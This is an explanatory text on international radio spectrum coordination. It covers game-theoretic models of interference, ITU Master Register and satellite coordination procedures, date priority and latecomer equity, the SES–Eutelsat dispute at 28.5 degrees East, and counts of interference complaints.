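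The threat is credible in this example because once A has permanently spread its power, B does best by spreading too. Etkin and colleagues show that repeated play can support any achievable division that gives every party more than it would get if all spread, as long as the parties value the future enough.

Permanent retaliation simplifies the math but would be a bad policy. A faulty transmitter can cause interference that nobody intended, and two states that abandoned their agreement over it would both lose. A state that retaliated by interfering would also break the ITU Constitution. It can more easily retaliate by making the other side's next request for coordination slow and difficult. The calculation would be similar, but how much the other side must value the future to keep cooperating would depend on how soon it needed to make such a request.

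Repeated play also requires parties who will meet again and know each other. *Coordination protocol for inter-operator spectrum sharing in co-primary 5G small cell networks* (2015) contrasts mobile operators, whose number is fixed and whose identities are public and lasting, with the users of licence-exempt bands, whose number has no limit. States are more like the operators, since a country cannot change its neighbours or reappear under another name. But the people who run its government change, and a minister who expects to leave office next year may put much less weight on the future than the country would.

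The parties must also know how strongly they interfere with each other, and each may gain by misreporting it. Etkin and colleagues propose checks, such as test messages that a receiver could not decode if it had exaggerated the strength of the signal reaching it. Another check compares the reported signal strengths with the possible locations of the transmitters and receivers. In international coordination, engineers on both sides can make similar calculations from the technical details each administration files, if those details are true.

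### When only one side suffers

These threats work because each side can hurt the other. Suppose instead that A's signal reaches B's receivers at full strength but B's signal never reaches A's. If both keep to their halves of the band, each still gets 3.83. But A can use the whole band without interference and get 6.66, while B falls to 0.79. If B responds by spreading its power across the whole band too, it gets 0.99 and A still gets 6.66.

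However much A values the future, its choice stays the same, because B has no way to punish it. Etkin and colleagues prove more generally that no equilibrium can give a system less than the rate it would get if everyone spread, because the system can always secure that rate. Here that rate is 6.66, well above what the agreement offers.

Radio astronomy is the clearest example of interference that does not solve itself. A radio telescope receives faint natural emissions from space and transmits nothing. If a satellite operator or broadcaster swamps the telescope with its signal, its own service is unaffected, and the astronomers cannot interfere in return. Moving or filtering the signal may cost money, so the operator or broadcaster is better off interfering unless it has some other reason not to. That reason may come from a licence that requires it to protect the telescope, or from a government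 that has its own observatories to protect.

Many pairs of stations fall between mutual and one-way interference. A high-power transmitter next to a low-power one usually has the advantage, as Rear Admiral Manney told the US senators in 1908. But location can matter as much as power. Etkin and colleagues compare two pairs of systems in which one transmitter has ten times the power of the other. In the first pair, all signals travel about equally well, and the weak system cannot enforce the division that is fair by their measure. In the second, the weak transmitter's signal reaches the strong system's receiver ten times as well as that system's own signal does, so the weak system can cause enough interference to make the fair division hold.

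In these results, such imbalances usually do modest harm. When signals are weaker than the noise, a system loses at most about 5 per cent of its fair rate because the other system does not cooperate. When signals are ten times as strong as the noise, it can lose half, but only if one system suffers far more than the other.

### Two mobile operators at a border

Interference can lead an operator to use more power than its neighbour would like, and so can the wish to attract customers. *Border Games in Cellular Networks* (Félegyházi, Čagalj and colleagues, 2007) models two mobile operators that use the same band on opposite sides of a national border. Each base station sends a pilot signal, which phones use to choose a network. A stronger pilot attracts more phones, including some from across the border.

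Their simulation placed two base stations 500 metres apart and compared the standard pilot power of 2 watts with the power each operator would choose for itself. With ten customers in the area, both operators chose 6 watts but earned the same as at 2 watts, because the increases cancelled each other out. With 100 customers, both chose 0.5 watts and earned more than at the standard power, because each station could fill its capacity with a weak pilot. The best possible joint income was about 1.4 times the joint income at the standard power.

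In the crowded case, both operators would have done better to ignore the standard, so a rule with the wrong numbers gives even cooperative parties a reason to break it.

The authors then added the costs of high power, including maintenance, possible lawsuits and damage to reputation. When there were few customers, these costs turned the choice into a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B uses standard power | B uses high power |
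|---|---|---|
| A uses standard power | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A uses high power | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

They chose these numbers to show the structure and did not measure them. The result also depends on their assumption that the customers an operator wins with high power are worth more than the cost of that power. If lawsuits or a bad reputation cost more than those customers bring in, standard power becomes the better choice whatever the other operator does. With the numbers in the table, the threat of ending the agreement would deter an operator that valued the next period at least half as much as the present one.

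The model is also biased toward competition, because in it no customer belongs to either network. In practice, most people near a border subscribe to an operator in their own country, and their phones connect to a foreign network mainly by accident. That should reduce the gain from a stronger pilot signal, but the size of the reduction would depend on what the operators charge each other for roaming.

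### Where self-interest is enough

Two states will keep a radio agreement without any threat if each receives the other's signal about as strongly as its own, both have services they want to protect, and there is enough spectrum for both. Neighbouring broadcasters of similar power nearly meet these conditions, at least for their listeners near the border. If the interference is mutual but weaker, each side can gain by cheating, and the agreement holds only if they expect to deal with each other for long enough and can trace a breach to its source.

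When interference runs only one way, the party causing it has no such reason to comply. This may help explain why Italy's neighbours have complained for so long about its FM stations, if foreign stations disturb Italian listeners less than Italian stations disturb listeners abroad. Domestic politics could also explain it. Jamming is different again, because the jammer wants to disrupt the other side's reception.

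But states rarely share only one frequency. A country whose television signal swamps a neighbour's station may depend on the same neighbour to keep a radar band clear or to agree to a satellite. If the two governments treat these matters together, the neighbour can respond in a band where it has some power, which gives both countries a reason to avoid interference. A private broadcaster with a single transmitter in 1926 had nothing comparable to offer or withhold. The link between bands is political rather than physical, so it works only if the officials who handle radar are willing to retaliate over television.

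## What does an entry in the Master Register protect, and against whom?

When two states want the same frequency, each may stay on it and wait for the other to move. The Master Register often settles which one should move. Under No. 8.1 of ITU's Radio Regulations, states' international rights and duties over frequency assignments come from having those assignments recorded in the register or, in bands that states have divided up in advance, from the agreed plan. The main right is international recognition, which No. 8.3 gives to assignments that the Bureau has recorded with a favourable finding.

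The right belongs to a government and applies against other governments. The same entry may give it a strong case against one neighbour and a weak one against another, depending on which government filed first and whether the two reached an agreement.

Recording can help even a station that cannot retaliate, such as a radio telescope. No. 11.12 allows a government to notify the frequencies a particular telescope receives. Once the Bureau has recorded them with a favourable finding, a neighbouring country planning a transmitter has to consider them.

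### What the Bureau checks

The Bureau first examines the notice under No. 11.31, comparing it with the Table of Frequency Allocations and other provisions of the Regulations, such as power limits. A notice for a television satellite in a band allocated only to ships would fail, even if no ship ever came within range.

A government whose notice fails can still get the station into the register, but only by undertaking to operate it under No. 4.4. The station must then not cause harmful interference to stations that follow the Regulations, and it cannot claim protection from interference they cause. The Bureau records the assignment for information only. If the station interferes with one that passed the first examination, No. 8.5 requires it to eliminate the interference as soon as it is informed.

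Under No. 11.32, the Bureau then checks whether the government has completed the coordination that the Regulations require for that service and band. If so, the Bureau records the assignment and the names of the administrations that agreed; otherwise, it normally returns the notice.

If agreement were always required, any earlier user could block a newcomer by refusing it. For most satellites, and for many ground stations that share bands with them, the notifying government can therefore declare that it could not complete coordination. The Bureau then assesses the probability of harmful interference between the new assignment and the earlier ones. If the finding is favourable, it records the assignment without the missing agreement. Otherwise it returns the notice, but the government may resubmit it and insist. Under No. 11.41, the Bureau must then enter the assignment and note the administrations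 whose assignments led to the unfavourable finding.

### Two satellites on the same frequency

Suppose state A files for a geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator. A gets the agreements it needs, launches the satellite and receives a favourable finding. Two years after A's filing, state B files for a satellite at a nearby position on the same frequencies. A does not agree, the Bureau finds that harmful interference is likely, and B insists on an entry under No. 11.41.

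Both satellites are now in the register. If B's satellite causes harmful interference to A's, No. 11.42 requires B to end the interference immediately after receiving a detailed report of it. If the two governments try and fail to resolve the problem, the Bureau must take the case to the Board, which can cancel B's entry. B cannot use No. 11.42 against A. It could still appeal to the general duty in Article 45 of the ITU Constitution to avoid harmful interference, but A would reply that B went ahead knowing the risk.

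If state C files after both A and B, it must take B's entry into account because that entry has a favourable finding under No. 11.31. If C cannot reach agreement with B, the Bureau will test C's notice against B's satellite too. C may therefore have to give way to B, even though B has to give way to A.

| Station causing harmful interference | Station suffering it | Position under the Regulations |
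|---|---|---|
| B, recorded later without A's agreement | A, recorded first | B must eliminate it immediately (No. 11.42) |
| A | B | B has only the general duty to rely on |
| C, recorded last without B's agreement | B | C must eliminate it immediately (No. 11.42) |
| A station recorded for information only | A, B or C | That station must eliminate it immediately (No. 8.5) |
| A, B or C | A station recorded for information only | That station cannot claim protection (No. 4.4) |

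B's position can improve. If A later agrees to coordination, the Bureau removes the note from B's entry. If A had filed but never brought a satellite into use in the time allowed, the Bureau would have had to review the finding against B.

### What the earlier date is worth

A's advantage over B is called date priority, and it comes from the procedure. The Bureau examines complete notices in the order it receives them. If a later notice has a technical bearing on an earlier one, the Bureau must decide the earlier one first. When B cannot reach agreement with A, the Bureau checks B's satellite against both recorded assignments and published coordination requests that have not yet led to a notification. A can therefore gain priority over B years before either has a satellite in orbit. Under No. 7.5A, a station gains no priority by starting to operate before the required procedure.

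The later filer also has to try to adapt first. This rule is clearest in No. 9.4 of the Regulations, which covers satellites that do not need formal coordination. The government planning the new satellite must first explore every possible solution that leaves other networks unchanged. It may ask the other governments to look for ways to accommodate it only if it finds none, and all of them must then make every possible effort to find adjustments they can accept.

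In formal coordination, No. 9.53 of the Radio Regulations requires both sides to make "every possible mutual effort" to overcome the difficulties, whereas a landowner has no duty to rearrange their land for a newcomer. A government that objects must supply information about the assignments on which it bases its objection and offer any suggestions it can. If a government does not reply in time, the Regulations may treat it as having promised not to complain about interference from the new station.

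In its rule of procedure on No. 9.6, the Board seems to deny that date priority exists at all. It calls coordination "a two way process" and holds that no administration obtains "any particular priority" by starting first (ITU, 2025). The Regulations identify which administrations B must approach, but the Board does not read this as a ranking of rights to a position in orbit.

The rule and the advantage are compatible if A has a right to be asked but no right to refuse without good reason. B must approach A because A filed first. If A is unreasonable, B can still enter the register under No. 11.41. But B might then have to silence its satellite whenever A reported harmful interference, and investors may not want to fund it on those terms. A therefore has considerable bargaining power. The Regulations require A to negotiate in good faith, but neither the Bureau nor the Board can make it do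 so.

ITU conferences have also tried to limit how long the advantage lasts. Under the 2003 version of Resolution 2, registering frequencies for satellites gives no country "any permanent priority" and creates no obstacle to other countries' systems. Countries that have registered must take "all practicable measures" to help newcomers, particularly developing countries. The resolution does not define "practicable", so a government with a crowded orbital position can claim that it can do very little to help.

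A government has seven years from the date the Bureau receives its complete filing to bring a satellite's frequencies into use. In geostationary orbit, this requires keeping a satellite that can use those frequencies at the notified position for 90 days in a row. If use later stops for more than six months, the government must report it, and normally has three years from the date use stopped to resume.

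The Bureau can check such reports against satellites' actual orbits. Germany reported that its COURIER-3 system had suspended use on 2 November 2024, when two satellites left orbit. According to ITU's minutes of the Board's March 2026 meeting, the Bureau noticed that the satellites' orbits had differed considerably from the notified ones since 3 March 2024. Germany agreed to the earlier date, which brings the end of a three-year suspension forward by eight months.

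A working satellite is much harder to dislodge. Under the 2003 version of Resolution 4, satellite assignments "shall not be considered perpetual". Each notice states a period of operation, which may not exceed the period for which the network was designed. But a government can extend the period by asking more than three years before it ends, and the resolution sets no limit on the number of extensions. The government can also replace the satellite with another at the same frequency and position, provided that this does not make interference with others more likely. A country that keeps replacing its satellites may therefore hold a position for decades. If a government lets the period run out and ignores the Bureau's letter, the Bureau marks the entry with a symbol showing that it does not conform to the resolution.

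### From the Berne list to the Master Register

The Berne list of 1906 was only a directory. The 1927 rules required governments to give notice of stations likely to interfere abroad, and a government could then cite the date of its notice when a newer station interfered with its own. But the Berne bureau mainly published what governments sent. It did not judge whether a new station would interfere with one already on the list, and a government could list a frequency it was not using.

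The 1947 conference in Atlantic City created the eleven-member International Frequency Registration Board to examine notices before recording them. The Master Register grew out of this work. Early entries now had a practical effect, because a later station had to pass a technical examination that took existing entries into account. The present Bureau and Board took over these tasks in the 1990s.

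Later conferences weakened the position of early users, at least on paper. In 1979 states began an experiment in which governments stated how long a satellite assignment would remain valid, though they could not agree on a single period. In 1988 they added the principle that coordination is a two-way process, which is still in No. 9.53. These changes concerned satellites, where a few countries had started early and good orbital positions were limited.

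### What an operator loses by skipping the procedure

Suppose a company persuades its government to let it transmit without coordination or notification, saving fees and perhaps years of negotiation. Another state then plans a station on the same frequency. The Bureau has no entry for the first station, so it cannot protect it when examining the new one. Once the Bureau has recorded the new station, the company is interfering with an internationally recognized assignment. If the company's government files now, it is the later party, however long the company has been transmitting.

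How much this matters depends on how long the company expects to need the frequency. If, for illustration, the chance that a conflicting station will appear is 5 per cent a year, the chance over a satellite's 15-year life is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. A company with a long-lived and expensive satellite therefore has good reason to pay for an entry, while one that wants to transmit for a few weeks may not.

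Governments behave as if entries are valuable. At the March 2026 meeting, the Board faced nine requests for more time to bring satellite frequencies into use or back into use, from Japan, South Korea, Spain, Oman, Iran, Italy and the United Kingdom. A government that expected others to ignore the register would have little reason to ask for more time. But not every filing is worth keeping. According to the minutes, the Bureau cancelled two American satellite filings because nobody had paid the fees.

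Italy's FM stations show what a state loses by having no entry, and the limits of that loss. Italy now wants to regularise stations it never coordinated. It has asked the Bureau to help register them and says it expects "fair and effective cooperation" from its neighbours. Chantal Beaumier, a member of the Board, replied that neighbours could not be expected to accept registration of stations that had caused them harmful interference. Twenty years of use have given Italy no legal claim and have made its neighbours less willing to help.

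But the stations were on the air for those twenty years. Croatia has sent some 11,700 interference reports and told the Board that nothing had improved. An entry helps little against a station whose owner does not need protection in return, because that owner loses nothing by not having an entry. Italy's neighbours seem to have learned this. When Italy began using two channels for digital radio that the regional plan had not given to any country, they objected strongly, although nobody had reported interference. They feared a repeat of what had happened with FM, and some wanted to use the channels themselves.

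An entry's value also depends on other governments taking recorded assignments into account, which they have reason to do if they expect the same treatment for their own. This resembles an assurance game. If enough governments started ignoring entries, filing would become a waste of money even for governments that had always filed.

### Latecomers

Date priority favours countries that had the money and engineers to file early. When a poorer country is ready for its first satellite, the best positions may already be taken. It may have to accept a smaller coverage area or less power, buy better antennas, or spend years negotiating with several governments. Harvey Levin, an economist who studied the radio spectrum, called these burdens latecomer costs. They seem especially unfair because the preamble to the Radio Regulations describes frequencies and orbits as limited natural resources to which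 countries should have equitable access.

Early users have some claim to protection. Resolution 4 recognises that investment in a satellite is a heavy burden, which operators need to pay off over a realistic period. Few would invest if any later arrival could displace them. Moving an existing satellite to make room would also cost money, so abolishing date priority would shift some of the cost of crowding from the newcomer to the earlier user. This justifies protection for the life of a satellite, and perhaps some time to recover the investment, but it is a weaker argument for letting the same country renew its position indefinitely. According to ITU, the Board suggested in a report on equitable access that a process might be needed to revalidate satellite filings after 15 years. Such a review would leave most first investments alone and give latecomers a chance at the positions afterwards.

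States have answered the objection mainly with plans that reserve capacity before anyone needs it. Appendix 30B of the Regulations, which goes back to the 1988 conference, gives each country an allotment in certain bands for a satellite serving its own territory. A country that has never filed for a satellite still has its allotment, and later filers must protect it. The Board's report describes the procedures in planned bands as mainly intended to provide equitable access.

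Reserving capacity also has drawbacks. A country that cannot afford a satellite gets no service from its allotment, yet others still have to design their satellites around it. A satellite that covers one small country may also never attract enough customers to pay for itself. Neighbours can share one, but they then need different coverage from what the plan gave each of them. In July 2025, Angola asked the Board on behalf of 16 southern African states to allow eight filings under Resolution 170, a special procedure meant to improve access to the planned bands (ITU, 2025). The Bureau published the eight filings in February 2026. These states' need for a special procedure suggests that their allotments had not been enough to get them a satellite.

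For short-wave broadcasting, governments instead submit their schedules to the Bureau twice a year. The Bureau calculates which broadcasts would clash, and the broadcasters or their governments try to resolve the clashes before the season starts. Article 12 of the Regulations bases this process on equal rights for all countries, and governments that coordinate their schedules with each other in advance gain no priority. A newcomer can therefore enter on much the same terms as everyone else. This is practical because short-wave stations can change frequency each season, and have to anyway as conditions in the upper atmosphere change. A satellite operator, by contrast, cannot rebuild its equipment in orbit every six months.

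### The backlog

All of this depends on the Bureau processing filings in reasonable time, which it cannot do for satellite coordination requests. By March 2026, publication took 14 months instead of the four that No. 9.38 allows, partly because of unrealistic filings for huge numbers of satellites.

A government keeps its date while it waits, because the date depends on when the Bureau received the complete filing. But the seven years for bringing the satellite into use run from the same day, so a fourteen-month wait uses up a sixth of that time. Other administrations' four months for replying begin only after publication. Operators can start talking earlier, though they may not yet know every government they will have to negotiate with. Later filers are also worse off, because they have to plan around requests the Bureau has not finished examining.

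The delay had been shrinking slowly since the middle of 2025. At its last meeting of that year, the Board worried that ITU's budget would leave too few resources for processing satellite filings, as ITU (2025) reported. A recruitment freeze made this worse until ITU lifted it in early 2026. The backlog had also contributed to the shortage of money, because ITU's accounting rules did not let the Bureau count about 4.2 million Swiss francs in fees that operators had already paid for filings it had not yet published. It had not sent invoices for another 3.8 million.

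In March 2026 the Bureau was hiring four specialists and hoped to clear the backlog within 9 to 12 months of their start, ideally before the 2027 conference. The Director said that meeting the four-month limit over the longer term would be extremely challenging if unrealistic filings continued.

Yvon Henri, another member of the Board, gave the most serious warning at the meeting, that a long backlog could lead administrations and operators to disregard the Radio Regulations and so endanger the rights that come from them. He named nobody who had already stopped waiting. The risk is plausible because an operator with a satellite ready to launch loses revenue every month, while the benefit of an entry may come years later. If only a few operators went ahead early, they would mostly harm their own position, since No. 7.5A gives them no priority. If many did, governments that had waited for their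 entries would find that a growing share of the satellites around them had never gone through the procedure.

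## How do two states settle a satellite coordination dispute?

Governments that follow the satellite procedure spend much of their time negotiating with each other, under rules set by Article 9 of the ITU's *Radio Regulations*. Suppose state A operates a geostationary satellite and state B wants to put one nearby on the same frequencies, in a band that no plan divides among states in advance.

A dish on the ground picks up some signal from either side of the satellite it points at, and a small dish picks up more than a large one. A's and B's satellites can therefore interfere with reception for each other's customers, even though two satellites one degree apart in this orbit are about 740 kilometres from each other and unlikely to collide.

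### From filing to notification

B must coordinate before it notifies the Bureau of the new satellite's frequencies or starts using them. Its administration sends the Bureau a coordination request with the satellite's orbital position and technical details. The Bureau asks for anything missing, checks the request against the frequency table and other rules, and works out which existing or earlier-filed networks need coordination with the new one. It then publishes the request and names the administrations responsible for those networks.

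For four months, an administration that the Bureau left off this list can ask to be added, and B can ask the Bureau to remove one that is on it. Each must give technical reasons, which the Bureau studies before publishing any change. If an administration was not on the list and does not ask to join in time, the Regulations treat it as having agreed not to complain if B's satellite interferes with its stations, and to keep its own stations from interfering with B's satellite.

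Administrations on the list have the same four months to agree or object. If A does neither, B can ask the Bureau to step in. The Bureau asks A for a decision, waits 30 days, then sends a reminder giving A 15 more. If A still does not answer, the Regulations treat it as having made the same two promises, so A cannot block B by not replying.

If A objects, the two sides exchange technical data and negotiate by letter, by phone or in meetings. The operators' engineers usually do much of this work because they know the satellites best. Officials take part because only an administration can report the result to the Bureau. The two sides also have to agree on how to calculate the interference. They usually start from ITU's technical recommendations, but they may agree on other methods and limits as long as this does not harm other countries.

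Once the two states agree, they tell the Bureau about any changes to their networks. The Bureau publishes the changes and marks them as the result of a joint effort that deserves "special consideration". If a change that helps A affects a third country, B may have to coordinate with that country too. B can notify its frequencies up to three years before it plans to use them.

If A and B cannot agree on how much interference is acceptable, either can ask the Bureau for an assessment. The Bureau sends its conclusions to both, but neither has to accept them. If the disagreement continues, B must wait until six months after its request is published before it notifies the Bureau of its frequency assignments. This restriction is mild, since A already had four of those months to reply.

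Jakhu calls the whole process "merely a bilateral negotiation" and writes that the state that registered first has no legal obligation to accommodate a latecomer. The second claim goes too far, because No. 9.53 requires both states to make an effort. But the first state can make an effort and still refuse the latecomer's terms, so the duty may not help the latecomer much.

### Which networks count as affected

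The Bureau first checks the distance between the satellites. In each band, a *coordination arc* extends a set number of degrees to either side of the proposed position. B must coordinate with networks inside the arc that use overlapping frequencies.

The version of Appendix 5 that ITU adopted in 2015 sets the arc at 7 degrees for the main satellite bands around 4 and 6 gigahertz, and at 6 degrees for those around 11, 12 and 14 gigahertz. ITU's *World Radiocommunication Conference 2023 (WRC-23) Final Acts* (2024) revise Appendix 5 again. These two arcs have probably stayed the same, because a footnote to No. 11.32A in the current Regulations, on how the Bureau should assess interference, still uses 7 and 6 degrees for these bands.

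The arc used to be wider. ITU (2001) recommended 10 degrees, because a design compatible with nearby satellites will probably be compatible with distant ones too. If there were a satellite every 2 degrees, a 10-degree arc would require talks about ten networks, and a 7-degree arc about six. A narrower arc therefore spares governments many negotiations over harmless interference. But the ITU also warned in 2001 that an arc alone may miss some of the affected networks.

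A second test, based on noise, applies to those networks. Engineers express the noise in a receiver as a temperature in kelvin, and interference from another satellite has the same effect as raising that temperature. Appendix 8 contains the method for calculating the rise, and the 2023 conference did not revise it. In the bands with an arc, an administration whose network is outside the arc can ask to join the coordination if the new satellite would raise that network's noise temperature by more than 6 per cent.

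Suppose A's receiver has a noise temperature of 500 kelvin and B's satellite would add 40. That is a rise of 8 per cent, so A can insist on coordination even if its satellite is outside the arc. If it were inside the arc, B would have to coordinate with A however small the rise.

The harm to A is small. Its signal stays the same while the noise grows by a factor of 1.08, so its signal-to-noise ratio falls by 10 × log₁₀(1.08), or about 0.33 decibels. By Shannon's formula, a link whose signal was ten times as strong as its noise would lose about 3 per cent of its capacity.

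The threshold is low partly because A may have several neighbours. If six satellites each added 6 per cent, the noise would rise by 36 per cent and A would lose 1.3 decibels. A low threshold also lets governments discuss a problem before launch, when B's design is much easier to change.

### What the two sides can trade

B can reduce the interference in several ways. The figures below continue the example and assume B's satellite would be 2 degrees from A's. They also use a common engineering rule that a dish's sensitivity to signals from the side is inversely proportional to the angle raised to the power of 2.5.

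| What B changes | Noise added to A's receiver | Rise | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 K | 8% | A may object |
| Cuts its power by a quarter | 30 K | 6% | Weaker signal for its own customers |
| Cuts its power by half | 20 K | 4% | Its customers may need larger dishes |
| Moves to 3 degrees away | about 15 K | 2.9% | It may disturb the neighbour on the other side |
| Leaves half the shared band to A | none in that half, 40 K in the other | 0% or 8% | It loses half its capacity in the band |

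B can also shape its beam so that less power falls on the countries where A has customers. B loses little business this way if it never planned to sell there, but a lot if both operators want the same market.

The 6 per cent threshold triggers negotiation, but it may be a poor limit for the operators to agree on. To get from 8 per cent down to 6, B has to cut its power by a quarter, so its own customers lose 1.25 decibels while A's gain only 0.08. The two operators together would probably do better if A accepted the 8 per cent and B gave it something in return, such as the same tolerance at another position where A is the newcomer. This is a good reason for the Regulations to let them choose their own limits.

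If A has filed for a satellite but will not launch it for several years, it can also let B use the frequencies until then. Under a footnote to No. 11.37 of the Regulations, the Bureau records B's assignment with a note that it is valid only for the agreed period, and B may not later cite its temporary use as a reason to keep using the frequencies. Without this protection, A might refuse for fear that it could never get B to stop.

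### If the talks fail

B can still insist on an entry in the Master Register without A's agreement, after telling the Bureau that it tried to coordinate and failed. B would then have to end any harmful interference that A reported. If A's satellite exists only on paper, B can also wait for A's seven-year deadline to pass.

A's bargaining position depends on how bad the interference would be. A can demand talks over an 8 per cent rise in noise, but it can make B stop only if the interference is harmful, and the resulting loss of 0.33 decibels would rarely qualify. The Bureau might also find harmful interference unlikely and record B's assignment without A's agreement. When the interference would be mild, A therefore has good reason to settle for the best terms it can get in the talks.

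When the interference would be severe, both sides would lose more by failing to agree, but the earlier filing protects A. Suppose the two operators would earn a total of 100 million euros a year from the shared frequencies if they reached an agreement. If neither had priority and each could ruin the other's service, each might expect to earn only 10 million without one. Agreeing would then gain them 80 million together, and if they split that gain equally, each would earn 50 million in total.

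Now suppose A filed first. Without an agreement, A might expect to earn 70 million, after losing some customers while it waited for B to respond to its reports, and B might still expect 10 million. An agreement would then gain them only 20 million in total. If they split that equally, A would get 80 million and B 20 million. Without the agreement, A would lose an eighth of that income and B half, so A could probably wait longer. These figures are invented, but they show how a filing date can be worth a lot of money even when both sides want to avoid interference.

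The interference may also be unequal. A satellite that broadcasts at high power to large dishes suffers little interference from a weak neighbour but can cause it a lot. If the stronger satellite is also the earlier one, the newcomer has very little to bargain with. If the newcomer is stronger, the earlier satellite's filing date matters more, because its operator cannot protect itself by interfering in return.

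### SES and Eutelsat at 28.5 degrees East

One of the best-documented disputes was formally between two companies, SES of Luxembourg and Eutelsat of France. Both claimed frequencies at the neighbouring orbital positions of 28.2 and 28.5 degrees East, from which broadcasters sent hundreds of television channels to homes in Britain and Ireland.

In 1999 the two companies signed a coordination agreement for certain orbital positions over Europe. In 2005 SES signed a separate agreement with Media Broadcast, a German company, and later relied on it to claim 500 megahertz of spectrum that Eutelsat was using. According to Eutelsat (2013), this agreement became known only in October 2012. Eutelsat said SES had broken the 1999 agreement and took SES to arbitration that month under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation in Paris. Eutelsat and Deutsche Telekom, the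 German telephone company, settled a related arbitration by February 2013 (Advanced Television, *Eutelsat and Deutsche Telekom settle sat-dispute*, 2013).

The arbitrators gave their first conclusions in the case against SES in September 2013. They found that SES had agreed to let Eutelsat use the disputed band for as long as Eutelsat held the "regulatory" right to it. Without that right, the 1999 agreement did not stop SES from using the band. The arbitrators had not yet decided whether Eutelsat held the right. It presumably came from a government's filing with the ITU, so the contract depended on the ITU's procedure.

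Each company said this supported its position. SES announced that it had won and would start transmitting on 4 October, according to Advanced Television's *SES and Eutelsat strike historic agreement*. Eutelsat said it would vigorously defend its right to use the band from the same date. But on 30 August a court in Bonn had granted Media Broadcast a preliminary injunction that barred Eutelsat from using the disputed frequencies if doing so caused harmful interference. Eutelsat planned to appeal and said it did not intend to cause such interference. Eutelsat stopped using the band on 3 October, SES took over, and Eutelsat's customers moved to the SES satellite.

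The companies settled in January 2014 with three agreements, which SES and Eutelsat (2014) announced together. The first ended the arbitration and left SES operating its satellites at the position. In the second, Eutelsat leased long-term capacity on SES satellites to sell to its own customers. The lease included 125 of the disputed 500 megahertz and another 250 megahertz that had not been part of the case. The third dealt with coordination under ITU rules at several positions over Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and set out the areas each company could cover and the power it could use.

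The two companies could not both go ahead, because a household dish cannot separate two satellites a fraction of a degree apart. Broadcasts from both on the same frequencies would have ruined each other, and both companies would have lost their customers. But the threat of interference does not explain why Eutelsat was the one to stop. The injunction and the arbitrators' first conclusions were probably a large part of the reason, and a national court could punish Eutelsat in a way that the ITU could not. The case is therefore weak evidence that operators give way without an authority to enforce the rules.

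By January 2014 Eutelsat was in a poor position to hold out, since SES was already transmitting and had the customers on its satellite. But SES also faced a risk, because the arbitrators still had to decide whether it had been entitled to sign the 2005 agreement, and Eutelsat might have claimed damages if they had ruled against SES. SES removed this risk and kept control of the satellites by leasing part of the capacity to Eutelsat. Eutelsat got a quarter of the disputed band back without having to launch its own satellite.

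The third agreement suggests that the companies also wanted to protect coordination at the other positions where they were neighbours, since continued hostility at 28.5 degrees could have made it harder. They could also trade a concession at one position for one elsewhere, as governments can across frequency bands.

The companies went to binding arbitration, although no state is known to have used the arbitration procedure in the ITU treaties. The companies had a contract to argue about, and national courts will usually enforce a commercial award against a company's assets. A government that won an ITU arbitration would have no comparable way to collect.

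### Why so little is public

SES and Eutelsat announced how much spectrum each would sell, but not the price of the lease or the power limits they had agreed on. The public usually learns less than this. Both companies were listed on the Paris stock exchange, and their investors wanted to know how the dispute would affect the business. The 2005 agreement with Media Broadcast stayed private for seven years, and might have remained so longer if SES had not needed it to support its claim.

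When two governments coordinate without a public dispute, the Master Register shows that they completed coordination, and the Bureau's circular may show what they changed in their networks. Neither has to include what one side paid or conceded elsewhere. Researchers can therefore count completed agreements but usually cannot tell whether the later filer gave way because of the filing date, the threat of interference or a good commercial offer.

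## How well do states comply, and does that show that the rules bind them?

ITU's published figures on radio interference mostly count complaints. In March 2026 the Bureau told the Board it had received 460 communications about harmful interference or breaches of the Regulations in the latest reporting period, according to ITU's minutes. The minutes do not give the length of that period. ITU's *Report to the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) presumably does, but only registered users can open it. The Board normally meets three times a year, so if the period was about four months, the Bureau was receiving about 1,400 a year.

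The 460 may not include space cases, because the figure came from the head of the Bureau's terrestrial department. His colleague for space services added only that space cases were at normal levels, apart from interference to satellite navigation. Space cases were a tiny part of the total in 2016, when the Bureau handled 26 reports of harmful interference in space services and 4,434 in terrestrial ones, according to ITU's *Objective R.1*. ITU's *Annual report on the implementation of the strategic plan* (2025) gives a total of more than 1,100 reports for 2024.

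The number of reports appears to have fallen by about three quarters in eight years, but a few long disputes can produce most of them. Croatia's roughly 11,700 reports about Italian stations, if spread evenly over the 20 years of the dispute, would average nearly 600 a year, or about half of the 2024 total. A lower count could therefore mean that one administration had given up reporting.

In 2024 there was about one report for every 3,400 entries in the Master Register, which holds roughly 3.7 million assignments on the ground and in space. This ratio is not a violation rate either, because several reports may concern the same station, and the station causing the trouble may have no entry.

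Interference and rule-breaking also don't always occur together. A faulty transmitter can cause harmful interference even when its government has followed every procedure. A government can also break the rules without disturbing anyone, as Italy apparently does on its two uncoordinated digital radio channels.

### How a complaint reaches the Bureau

The procedure in Article 15 of the Regulations determines which cases are counted. The Bureau explained this procedure to national officials in *Harmful interference (Terrestrial services)* (ITU, 2024).

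When listeners near a border hear a foreign programme on a local station's frequency, their administration first has to find the source. Monitoring stations in different places can each take a bearing on the signal, and the transmitter should be near the point where the bearings cross. If its own stations cannot locate the transmitter, the administration can ask other countries' monitoring stations for help.

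It then fills in the standard form in Appendix 10 of the Regulations and sends it to the administration responsible for the transmitter. A government may need to supply details such as the location of the source, the time, the frequency and bandwidth, and the measured signal strength. Monitoring stations or operators may also deal with the case directly between themselves.

The other administration must acknowledge the report as soon as possible, but this does not mean it accepts responsibility. If the interference affects a safety service, the administration must investigate promptly and take remedial action. Breaches of other rules are reported on a separate form, and the administration that receives it must establish the facts and act on them.

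Acknowledging a complaint quickly may do little to stop the interference. Sweden and Russia have set up contact points for interference cases, and Russia quickly acknowledged a Swedish complaint about the satellite Astra 4A. The interference was still going on when the Board met in March 2026.

If direct contact fails, the affected administration can turn to the Bureau, which checks whether each station has an entry in the Master Register and looks for the cause of the interference. The Bureau can also ask countries in the international monitoring system for measurements. If its recommendations do not end the interference, the case can go to the Board and then to a conference.

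The Bureau's figures don't include problems that two operators solve by phone. The governments or operators concerned settle most international cases between themselves, so the figures make the system look less successful than it is.

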